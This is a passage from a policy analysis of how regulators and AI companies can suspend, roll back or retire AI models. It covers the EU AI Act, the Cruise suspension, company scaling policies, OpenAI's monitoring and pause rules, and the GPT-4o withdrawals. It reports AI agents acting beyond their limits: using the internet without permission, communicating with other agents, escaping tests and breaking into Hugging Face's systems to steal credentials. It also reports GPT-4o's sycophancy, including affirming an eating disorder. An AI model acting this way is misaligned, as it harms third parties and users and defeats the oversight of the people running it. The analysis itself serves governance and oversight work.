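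The Commission would normally begin by asking the provider for documents. If these are not enough, or if officials suspect that one of the most capable models could cause large-scale harm, the AI Office can evaluate the model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office can appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code. The office may also open a "structured dialogue", in which the provider can offer to reduce the risk. The Commission can then make those promises binding and close the case.

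The European Commission may be able to skip these steps before a recall. In the text it publishes, the Commission may ask a provider to mitigate a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The next line, on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, does not repeat that condition, so the Commission has to show only that the measure is "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the text would let the Commission recall a model on less evidence than it would need to demand a better filter. A court would probably reject that reading, because EU law requires official measures to be proportionate, and officials would struggle to defend recalling a model they had never examined. In an emergency, though, the missing condition might let the Commission act before a full evaluation was possible.

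Article 93 calls these measures requests, but a provider that refuses one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Cornelißen sets out. A company with €50 billion in sales could have to pay €1.5 billion, which is probably enough to make it treat a request as an order.

The article sets no deadline for the Commission's decision, no end date for a restriction and no conditions for lifting one. According to Springlex (2024), providers have the procedural rights of EU product-safety law, including ten working days to respond. A provider could also challenge a restriction in the EU's courts within two months. The restriction would stay in force during the case unless the judges suspended it.

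### The Commission has so far only asked questions

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). By early December, it had not used Article 93 against any model. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 providers received them, mostly companies not already in informal contact with the office.

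OpenAI and Anthropic received requests for information in the autumn, after their models had escaped from tests during the summer and broken into other organisations' computers. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In November the Commission asked for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

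The Commission may not have the power to punish these incidents. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both companies' models escaped during tests. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), a central question in the case is whether the law covers such escapes. People familiar with the investigation told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. Even if that argument succeeds, a recall would be an odd remedy for a laboratory incident, because there would be nothing to withdraw if the escaped model was never on sale in Europe. The Commission would have a much better case for a recall if it found the same behaviour in a model that Europeans were using.

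Critics want the EU to move faster. In an open letter, The Future Society and two other groups, joined by several researchers and members of the European Parliament, asked EU leaders to follow up the requests with every available step, up to removal from the market. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's incident from "a corporate blog post".

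Four months of questions is too short to show that the Commission is afraid to use its powers. It has no public evidence that either company's released models are an immediate danger in Europe, and asking questions first is reasonable. It also has few people to do the work. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). CAISI, which Rasser considers badly understaffed, is only slightly smaller.

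Italy's data protection authority has moved faster under an older law. In March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after making changes. The authority needed to find only a probable breach of privacy law, which is much easier to judge than whether a model poses a risk to the whole EU.

### How California suspended Cruise

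Cruise needed approval from the California DMV to run cars without a human driver and from the state's Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers. In August 2023 the commission voted to let Cruise run paid rides across San Francisco at all hours. The city had asked the commission to set safety requirements first, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), but could not stop the cars itself. A week after the vote, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet during the investigation, and Cruise agreed.

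On the night of October 2, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The driver fled. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. Its software then misread the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath. She suffered serious injuries.

Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day and played a video of the crash. The DMV said the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. It received the full video on October 13. Cruise insisted it had shown the full video at the first meeting. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it properly. That finding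 makes a deliberate edit unlikely, but it does not excuse Cruise. The staff knew about the dragging and never mentioned it, when an honest description of the crash would have started with it.

On October 24 the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits to deploy and test driverless cars, with immediate effect. Cruise could still test cars with a human at the wheel. In its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the agency explains that it can suspend permits when there is "an unreasonable risk to public safety", and that a suspension has no set length. Its two main grounds were that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* also reported both.

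The company had five days to appeal. Instead, it stopped its driverless cars across the United States, as *Cruise Shuts Down Self Driving Cars Due to California Safety Concerns* reports, although the DMV had no authority outside California. In November Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars so that they would stay stopped after a similar crash. Its chief executive resigned that month. Federal prosecutors later charged the company with giving investigators a false report, and it agreed to pay $500,000.

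Cruise never got its driverless permits back. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost and growing competition. The suspension, which lasted more than a year after the recall had fixed the fault, was also one of the causes. The temporary suspension became permanent without the DMV having to decide that it should.

The suspension was probably justified, mainly because the DMV was missing information. Cruise estimated in its recall filing that a similar crash might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, and a human driver had caused the first impact. A fault that rare might have called for only a software fix and a smaller fleet. But the DMV relied on Cruise to tell it about crashes, and after October 3 it could not be sure it was hearing about all of them. Even so, it let the cars keep running for 11 days after it received the full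 video.

### Robotaxis and Tesla since Cruise

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, shows what can happen when regulators have no permit to suspend. In the autumn of 2025, its cars in Austin, Texas, repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The school district counted about 20 cases and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo declined, but it changed its software and in December filed a recall covering more than 3,000 cars.

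Texas did not yet require a state permit for driverless cars, so state officials had none to suspend. The federal vehicle safety regulator was investigating, but it can order a recall only after establishing that there is a defect. The recall suggests that voluntary correction can work, but some of the violations happened after Waymo's first software update, and Waymo alone decided whether to keep driving while it worked on the fault.

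In December 2025 the California DMV ruled that the name "Autopilot" misled buyers about what Tesla's cars could do. It gave Tesla 60 days to correct its marketing or have its licence to sell cars in the state suspended for 30 days. Tesla stopped using the term and kept its licence. The case concerned advertising, so it is only partly comparable to the Cruise case. But unlike the Cruise order, the threatened suspension had a fixed length, and Tesla had a clear way to avoid it.

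In April 2025, the DMV also proposed rules that would let it limit the size of a company's fleet, or where and how fast its cars drive, without suspending the whole permit. Such rules would have let it order the fleet cut it requested from Cruise in August 2023.

### Who has to prove what

A permit system puts most of the burden of proof on the company. Cruise had to satisfy the DMV before its cars could carry passengers without a driver, and again before it could get a suspended permit back. The DMV needed a reason to suspend the permit, but Cruise could contest that reason only after the suspension.

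Under Article 93, the Commission has to justify removing a model that is lawfully on sale. The Act lightens that burden by making providers supply much of the evidence. Providers must keep technical documents, and those with the most capable models must also assess their risks. The Commission can fine providers that give misleading answers or refuse access to a model. But much of the evidence is companies' own accounts of themselves, and the open letter to EU leaders asked for the means to check it.

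High-risk systems will fall between the two. From December 2027, providers will have to confirm that these systems meet the Act's requirements before selling them, usually without an outside examiner.

The burden of proof matters most when the facts are unclear. The DMV could keep Cruise's cars off the road until the company had explained itself. When OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents did not satisfy the AI Office, it asked more questions while their models stayed on sale. A permit system will therefore probably leave fewer unsafe systems running but halt more safe ones. That tradeoff is easy to accept for robotaxis, because passengers can take ordinary taxis during a mistaken suspension.

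### Would permits suit general-purpose models?

A permit would have solved several problems with the order against Fable 5 by giving the government a power written for the purpose, published grounds for using it and a procedure for restoring the model. Officials could also have made honest reporting a condition of the permit. This would help even where experts disagree about a model's dangers, because it is usually possible to establish whether a company concealed something.

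Permit requirements would be much harder to set for a general-purpose model than for a driverless car. A driverless car does one job, and its permit can specify the streets, speeds and weather in which it may drive. Officials can compare its crashes per mile with those of human drivers. A general-purpose model may write a school essay, run a company's accounts and search for security flaws. There is no agreed measure of when such a model is safe enough, and no obvious human record to compare it with. An official asked to certify it as safe in general would have to either refuse nearly every model or approve them on weak evidence.

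Suspending a model's permit would also do more damage than suspending Cruise's if many other businesses depended on the model. Companies update their models often, and requiring a permit for each version could delay security fixes along with new features. A permit for an open-weight model would be useful only before the weights are published.

Political abuse is a more serious worry. A broad permit system might have let Lutnick do what he did in June 2026 with much less legal risk.

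A narrower permit could avoid some of these problems. It would apply only to frontier models that companies run on their own servers, and it would set only conditions that outsiders can check. A company might have to pass independent tests for a few specified dangers, report incidents fully and promptly, and prove that it can restrict one capability without shutting down the rest. Amodei's proposal for compulsory testing is close to this. If the company broke a condition, the regulator could suspend the affected capability at once, but the suspension would lapse after a few weeks unless an independent body confirmed it. The company would still have to prove that it had met the conditions, but the government would have to keep justifying the suspension.

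## Company thresholds set in advance: Anthropic's scaling policy and OpenAI's July 2026 incident

Large AI companies already set conditions like these for themselves. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar policies. Each describes abilities that would make a model too dangerous to release, or even to develop, without extra protection. A company can act on such a policy within minutes, without a statute or court order. But the same company judges whether its model has crossed the threshold, loses money if it has, and can rewrite the threshold.

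### How a company threshold works

One threshold in Anthropic's policy is a model's ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The company tests its models for this ability. A model that has it needs safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and better protection of the weights against theft. The company may promise to stop training the model, or to take it out of use, if those safeguards are missing.

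That last promise makes the policy a pre-committed trigger. Without it, the company has a plan for improving safety but can still choose whether to stop. Usually nobody has to invoke the promise. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached the weapons threshold, but the stricter safeguards were ready, so it released the model with them.

### Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2025

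The first version of the policy sorted models and safeguards into AI Safety Levels. This system, in wording quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic cannot keep up with its own safety procedures.

The October 2024 version kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but loosened the testing requirements. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company stopped naming its tests in advance and instead required a general argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six. Anthropic (2026) admitted on its updates page that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability.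 It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded, among other lessons, that the policy needed more flexibility.

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Under this version, if Anthropic could not adequately protect a model already in use, even with temporary measures, it would withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one.

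The same version narrowed the security standard, so Anthropic no longer had to protect its model weights against its own most sophisticated insiders. The company reasoned that weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and much less from theft by an employee. That reasoning is plausible, but the change came eight days before Anthropic first had to meet the standard, for Claude Opus 4, and no outsider had to approve it.

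### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the company's promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. Williams and Freund call this version the most significant update so far in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its stricter recommendations for the whole industry, and writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

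The version of Anthropic's scaling policy in force since July 8, 2026 still commits the company to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay until it could make a strong case that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it lost its lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards. It would then delay until its own safeguards were at least as good.

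Both situations are rare. A model counts as highly capable only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research. A model could help an amateur make a biological weapon and still fall far short of either condition. Anthropic also needs good information about its rivals' unreleased models, and it concedes that it often won't have enough.

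Suppose Anthropic learned that a model it was selling could help amateurs make a weapon and that the model's filters did not work. Version 2.2 of its scaling policy would have required Anthropic to contain the risk or withdraw the model. Under version 3.4, Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections and publish an account of the risk, but the policy does not require it to withdraw the model. A revision in April stated explicitly that the company may pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. It always had that discretion, and the earlier promise was meant to limit it.

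Anthropic's main reason for giving up the promise was competition. It argues that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Firstpost reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation. The competition argument has some force, because pausing a training run achieves little if a rival releases an equally capable model a month later. But Anthropic gave up the promise before the problem had appeared, since it acknowledges in the policy that "this situation has not yet arisen".

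The argument is also weaker for a model that people are already using. Withdrawing a dangerous model removes that danger at once, unless its users can get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic made this comparison with other companies' models when it defended Fable 5 in June, but its claim concerned one jailbreak, which it could test on those models. A general prediction about how rivals will behave is much harder to check.

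Many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that some now consider any lab's safety commitments worthless, and asks why others should make a promise that Anthropic could not. The company's defenders point out that it had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments. Critics answer that Anthropic employees had repeatedly told them the policy was binding.

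The timing supports the critics to some extent, because Anthropic removed the promise at about the time it might have started to matter. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, the company wrote that it found it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, though it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not. It may have removed the promise because keeping it was about to become burdensome. It may also have concluded, as it wrote, that the assessments had become too subjective to rely on.

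### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels. A model that reaches "High" must have adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" must also have them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of its own safety leaders, recommends what to do, but The Decoder notes that management makes the final decision.

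OpenAI used the higher threshold in August 2026, when its tests could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed the model's development, as the framework required, and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level. This is good evidence that a trigger set in advance can slow a frontier model's development, even before the company is certain of the danger. But Astra was not yet public, so no customer lost anything.

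Eleven days after announcing the slowdown, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI will decide how strict the new rules are. They may well be stricter, since the company had already added safeguards beyond the old ones, but they could also be weaker. When it last revised the framework, in April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

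Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Before the company releases a model that has reached one, an internal governance body must approve a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind (2025) extended this review to large-scale internal use, where nobody outside the company would see a failure.

All three companies have some procedure for models already in use. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months covering every model it offers to the public. OpenAI can reopen an assessment when new evidence appears, and Google DeepMind can revise its safety case. None of them now appears to promise to withdraw a deployed model if its safeguards fail. Their thresholds apply much more to releases and training than to reversals, which remain a matter of judgment.

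### Who inside the company can order a stop

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk report is adequate and whether development or deployment should go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic created the Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, to choose a majority of the company's board over time.

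Both the board and the Trust must approve a risk report if Anthropic is going ahead largely because rivals' models would pose the danger anyway. This lets the Trust reject the justification that a company under competitive pressure is most likely to use. But the Trust has no veto over changes to the policy itself, which the chief executive and the officer propose and the board approves after consulting the Trust. The board could therefore remove the Trust's veto even if the Trust objected.

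The policy does not describe how the board or the Trust could order a deployed model offline if the chief executive refused. The board could presumably replace him, but that would be slow in an emergency. Since April the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, and employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously.

The board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI announced in 2024 that this committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. That power covers new models, and it is less clear whether the committee could withdraw one already released over management's objections.

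Such powers also depend on employees and investors accepting their use. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he was back within five days after most of the staff threatened to leave. Any director thinking of overruling a chief executive on safety will remember this, even though the board had not been trying to stop a model.

Whoever decides whether to reverse a deployment also relies on staff to find the evidence. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that several senior safety staff, including the head of safety systems, had left by mid-August.

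### Who noticed the intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a hacking test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team had noticed an agent using the internet without permission and taking part in unauthorised communication between agents. The leaders who handled the next incident did not know how significant this was.

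On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test, but on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it, according to OpenAI's technical report. On July 5, after the agents overloaded an internal service, OpenAI took it offline and closed some of the gaps the agents had used. The company restarted the tests on July 7. The intrusion into Hugging Face began four days later, and OpenAI could probably have prevented it by keeping the tests off until it understood what the agents had been doing.

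Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, removed the attacker from its systems and called in the police. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack but that Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

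On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring picked up unusual activity on its internal systems, and staff began stopping the tests. The next day they found login credentials that matched those stolen from Hugging Face, and told that company. OpenAI made its role public on July 21. OpenAI had taken nearly eight weeks from the first recorded observation, and about three weeks from the June alarm, to stop the tests.

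Shutting everything down took longer. OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had stopped all work involving the family of research models responsible. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the main model and those derived from it, and on July 29 it shut down another copy it had missed. The company controlled all the copies, yet needed ten days to find and stop them. It would have had difficulty obeying a law that required it to comply with a shutdown order within an hour.

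OpenAI briefed its board's safety committee and hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. It told the public much less at first. Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that AI executives were demanding details and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions. The full report came out on August 26. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, published their own investigation the same day. OpenAI had asked them to assess the models' behaviour, so the public account of what OpenAI's staff knew and decided comes mainly from the company itself.

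### OpenAI's new rules for stopping

OpenAI's most useful change was to make pausing, rather than continuing, the default response to its most serious alerts. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), these alerts now go to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June the on-call staff could leave the test running because they saw no need to stop it, whereas the new rule would have required good evidence that nothing was wrong.

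OpenAI is also building a system that would stop a test automatically if nobody answered the alert, and it plans to clarify who may stop an activity and who may approve a restart. Its rules on this were probably not clear enough before the incident. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that by November the company could halt research work within 35 seconds of an order. The monitoring system has up to 30 minutes to raise an alert and staff have another 30 to assess it, so most of the delay would now come before anyone gives the order.

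Monitoring under these rules adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI also paused one stage of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and Fortune (2026) reported in August that its largest planned runs of this kind were still on hold. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, called the pause a positive sign and argued that laboratories should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. OpenAI paused without waiting for its competitors, which weakens Anthropic's case against acting alone, though a two-week pause is limited evidence.

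In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further. It proposes requiring developers to document their safety case before continuing any frontier training run of this type, so training would stop unless someone had justified it. But the rules about pausing and documentation apply to research, and OpenAI has announced no similar default for products that customers are using.

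### Can a company be trusted with its own trigger?

The incident shows why the company has to be able to act first. Hugging Face could remove the attacker from its own servers but could not identify the model or switch it off. No government could have sent OpenAI an order before July 20, because nobody knew that OpenAI was responsible. OpenAI's security staff began stopping the tests the same day they understood what was happening, faster than any of the regulators in the previous section acted.

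But OpenAI had this advantage for weeks and did not use it. The employees who saw the warning signs were not the ones who understood their importance, and the company had no rule requiring staff to refer the question to more senior people. There is no public evidence that anyone kept the tests running to protect revenue. A careless company with no conflict of interest could have made the same mistake, so removing the conflict would not be enough to prevent it.

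The conflict is more obvious when a product is involved. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using, took part in the intrusion, although the unreleased research model did most of it. OpenAI kept Sol on sale. It argued that its product safeguards would have made a difference, and reported that ChatGPT's normal setup could cut a model's tendency to break into computer systems during the test by a factor of more than 100. That is a good reason not to withdraw Sol. But OpenAI designed the test, ran it and earned money from the result, and a regulator would have wanted someone else to repeat it.

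It is harder to stop a company from rewriting its own trigger. California already requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and can punish them for not following it. But they can change the framework if they publish the new version and their reasons, so the law does little to stop a company from withdrawing a commitment. Anthropic also treats its scaling policy as voluntary and meets its legal duties through separate documents.

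A company that wanted people to rely on its threshold could make it harder to weaken. It could tighten its rules at once, but loosen them only with the consent of a body that has no financial stake, and only after several months' notice. Anthropic already has such a body, the Trust, but has given it only the right to be consulted. The notice period would matter as much as the consent, because it would prevent a company from removing a threshold just as one of its models was about to cross it.

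## OpenAI's withdrawals of GPT-4o and the users who reversed one

OpenAI's written thresholds cover dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so they did not help with GPT-4o, whose best-known fault was flattering people. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and never published its weights, so it could change or remove the model at any time. It did so in ChatGPT three times. In April 2025 it rolled back an update after a few days. In August 2025 it removed the model, then restored it when users protested. In February 2026 it retired the model and did not reverse the decision.

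### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. One change was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI concluded in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that this and other changes had together weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT responded with lines celebrating hunger.

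OpenAI's own testing of the new version had gone mostly well. The automated tests looked fine, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy (excessive flattery) for a while, yet the launch process included no test for it. OpenAI launched the new version on the basis of the favourable results despite the testers' concerns, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

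Staff watched usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they saw that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation), and this quickly reduced the problem. On Monday, April 28, they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The update was fully gone about five days after its release began. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

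OpenAI had not set a trigger for this rollback in advance, and it is hard to see what one could have been. In June 2025 the company rolled back a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after release. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. Such monitoring would probably have missed much of what GPT-4o was doing, because telling someone that a bad idea is brilliant seldom breaks a content rule.

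OpenAI then changed its launch rules so that problems with a model's personality or reliability would count as reasons to block a release, even if the metrics looked good and the only evidence was testers' judgment. It added sycophancy tests and planned trials with volunteers before some launches. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, which it had not done this time. These rules make a bad launch less likely, but none specifies when OpenAI must withdraw a model that people are already using.

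The rollback was easy because an earlier version was ready to go back into service, and hardly anyone could have grown attached to the new one in five days.

### The removal and return of August 2025

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5, made it the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Release Notes* presented the launch as a simplification, with one system switching between models automatically. OpenAI did not mention any danger in GPT-4o.

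Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that some of the angriest users had treated their preferred model as a therapist or friend. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o on X between August 6 and 14. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. One user called the model a partner in a creative business and described losing it without notice as a huge blow. Another, who had named the assistant Rui, wrote that "he's not Rui" without GPT-4o.

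Users also resented having no choice. Lai found that just over half of the posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed" also made demands about rights or consent, compared with about 15% of the rest. Only 31 posts used such words, so the pattern is suggestive at best. Although the study's posts are good evidence of what the protesters felt, they came from only 381 accounts and don't reliably indicate what ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users wanted.

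A day after replacing GPT-4o, OpenAI gave way and promised to bring it back, according to SQ Magazine's *OpenAI Restores GPT-4o After GPT-5 Backlash*. Complaints quickly filled a public question session that Altman held on Reddit, and some customers cancelled their subscriptions, according to Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. Altman admitted that OpenAI had "for sure underestimated" how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people, as quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*.

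OpenAI restored GPT-4o in two stages, for paying users only. Over the weekend, subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan could get it by changing a setting. On August 12, OpenAI put it back in the main menu for all paying users. Three days later, OpenAI also made GPT-5's personality warmer.

Altman set no end date for GPT-4o when OpenAI restored it. He said the company would "watch usage" when deciding how long to keep older models, according to Roth's *OpenAI Reintroduces GPT-4o in ChatGPT After User Backlash Over GPT-5*. He also promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to Thurrott's *ChatGPT’s Model Picker Brings Back 4o Model Alongside New GPT-5 Controls*.

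### The retirement of February 2026

OpenAI restricted the restored GPT-4o before retiring it. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, reports that changes like this became part of the controversy while GPT-4o was still in service. For safety, the switching was a sensible graduated measure because it removed GPT-4o only from the conversations where flattery could do the most harm, though these were often the ones that mattered most to attached users.

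On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. OpenAI (2026) wrote that newer models now had the warmth and creative ability users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

That percentage makes the group sound smaller than it was. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, notes that 0.1% could mean hundreds of thousands of people. OpenAI also calculated the percentage from a total that included everyone on the free plan, who could not select GPT-4o. Paying users had to pick it from a submenu for every new chat. Altman had made the model's survival depend on usage, but OpenAI decided who could use it and how easy it was to find.

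The announcement did not mention safety. But according to the same report, OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they were dropping GPT-4o partly because they found its potential for harm difficult to contain. Silberling (2026) reported in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that it was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy on the day it was retired.

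By then OpenAI was also facing lawsuits. On November 6, 2025, two legal groups filed seven cases on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative (誰が何をしたか覚えていよう's *OpenAIがGPT-4oの迎合性への社内警告を無視して早期公開し自殺や妄想を招いたとして7件の訴訟を起こされた*). OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) reported eight lawsuits by the time the model was retired, and attributed the retirement to concern about these harms. OpenAI has not publicly given that reason.

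OpenAI may have had a legal motive for silence. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in June, quotes the company's explanation of the April 2025 rollback as an admission that the model was faulty. A company that expects its explanations to be used against it has a good reason to blame low usage when it withdraws a product. That would be unfortunate, because users are more likely to accept a withdrawal if they know what the danger is.

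Neither low usage nor danger explains the terms of the retirement very well. Low usage alone gave OpenAI little reason to hurry, but users got only 15 days' notice, whereas users of another old model, o3, later got 90. If the model was dangerous, it is odd that business customers could keep using it inside their own customised chatbots until April 3. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* also confirms that it stayed available through the API, which lets developers build OpenAI's models into their own products. OpenAI may have thought that the risk was mostly to individuals who talked to the model for hours in ChatGPT, though a developer could use the API to build a companion app for the same people.

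### Why protest worked only once

The August protesters had no legal right to keep GPT-4o and no formal vote on its removal, but they could cancel their subscriptions and spoil the launch of GPT-5. O'Brien and colleagues had worried that companies would hesitate to withdraw a model once other businesses depended on it. GPT-4o's users showed that emotional dependence can also make a company hesitate.

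Lai explains the protest using the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit, when dissatisfied customers leave, and voice, when they complain. Someone who thinks of GPT-4o as a particular companion cannot take it to another provider, because it exists only on systems that OpenAI controls. Cancelling a subscription punishes the company but does not bring the companion back, so only complaining might. Wu's figures support this, with only 2.3% of classifiable posts mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. OpenAI's complete control over the model made it easy to withdraw, but also meant that everyone who wanted it back pressured OpenAI.

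The protest in February 2026 was larger, but it failed. Wu collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, and posting peaked around the retirement. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described a second user revolt, partly because users found the newer model cold. By then, however, few paying customers still used GPT-4o, the alternatives had improved, and OpenAI had given at least some warning. The lawsuits had also made keeping the model more expensive. In August 2025, OpenAI was mostly weighing customers' anger against the benefit of a simpler product. Six months later, it also had to consider what a jury might think of a company that kept selling GPT-4o after several families had blamed it for deaths.

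### Did users correct a mistake or prolong one?

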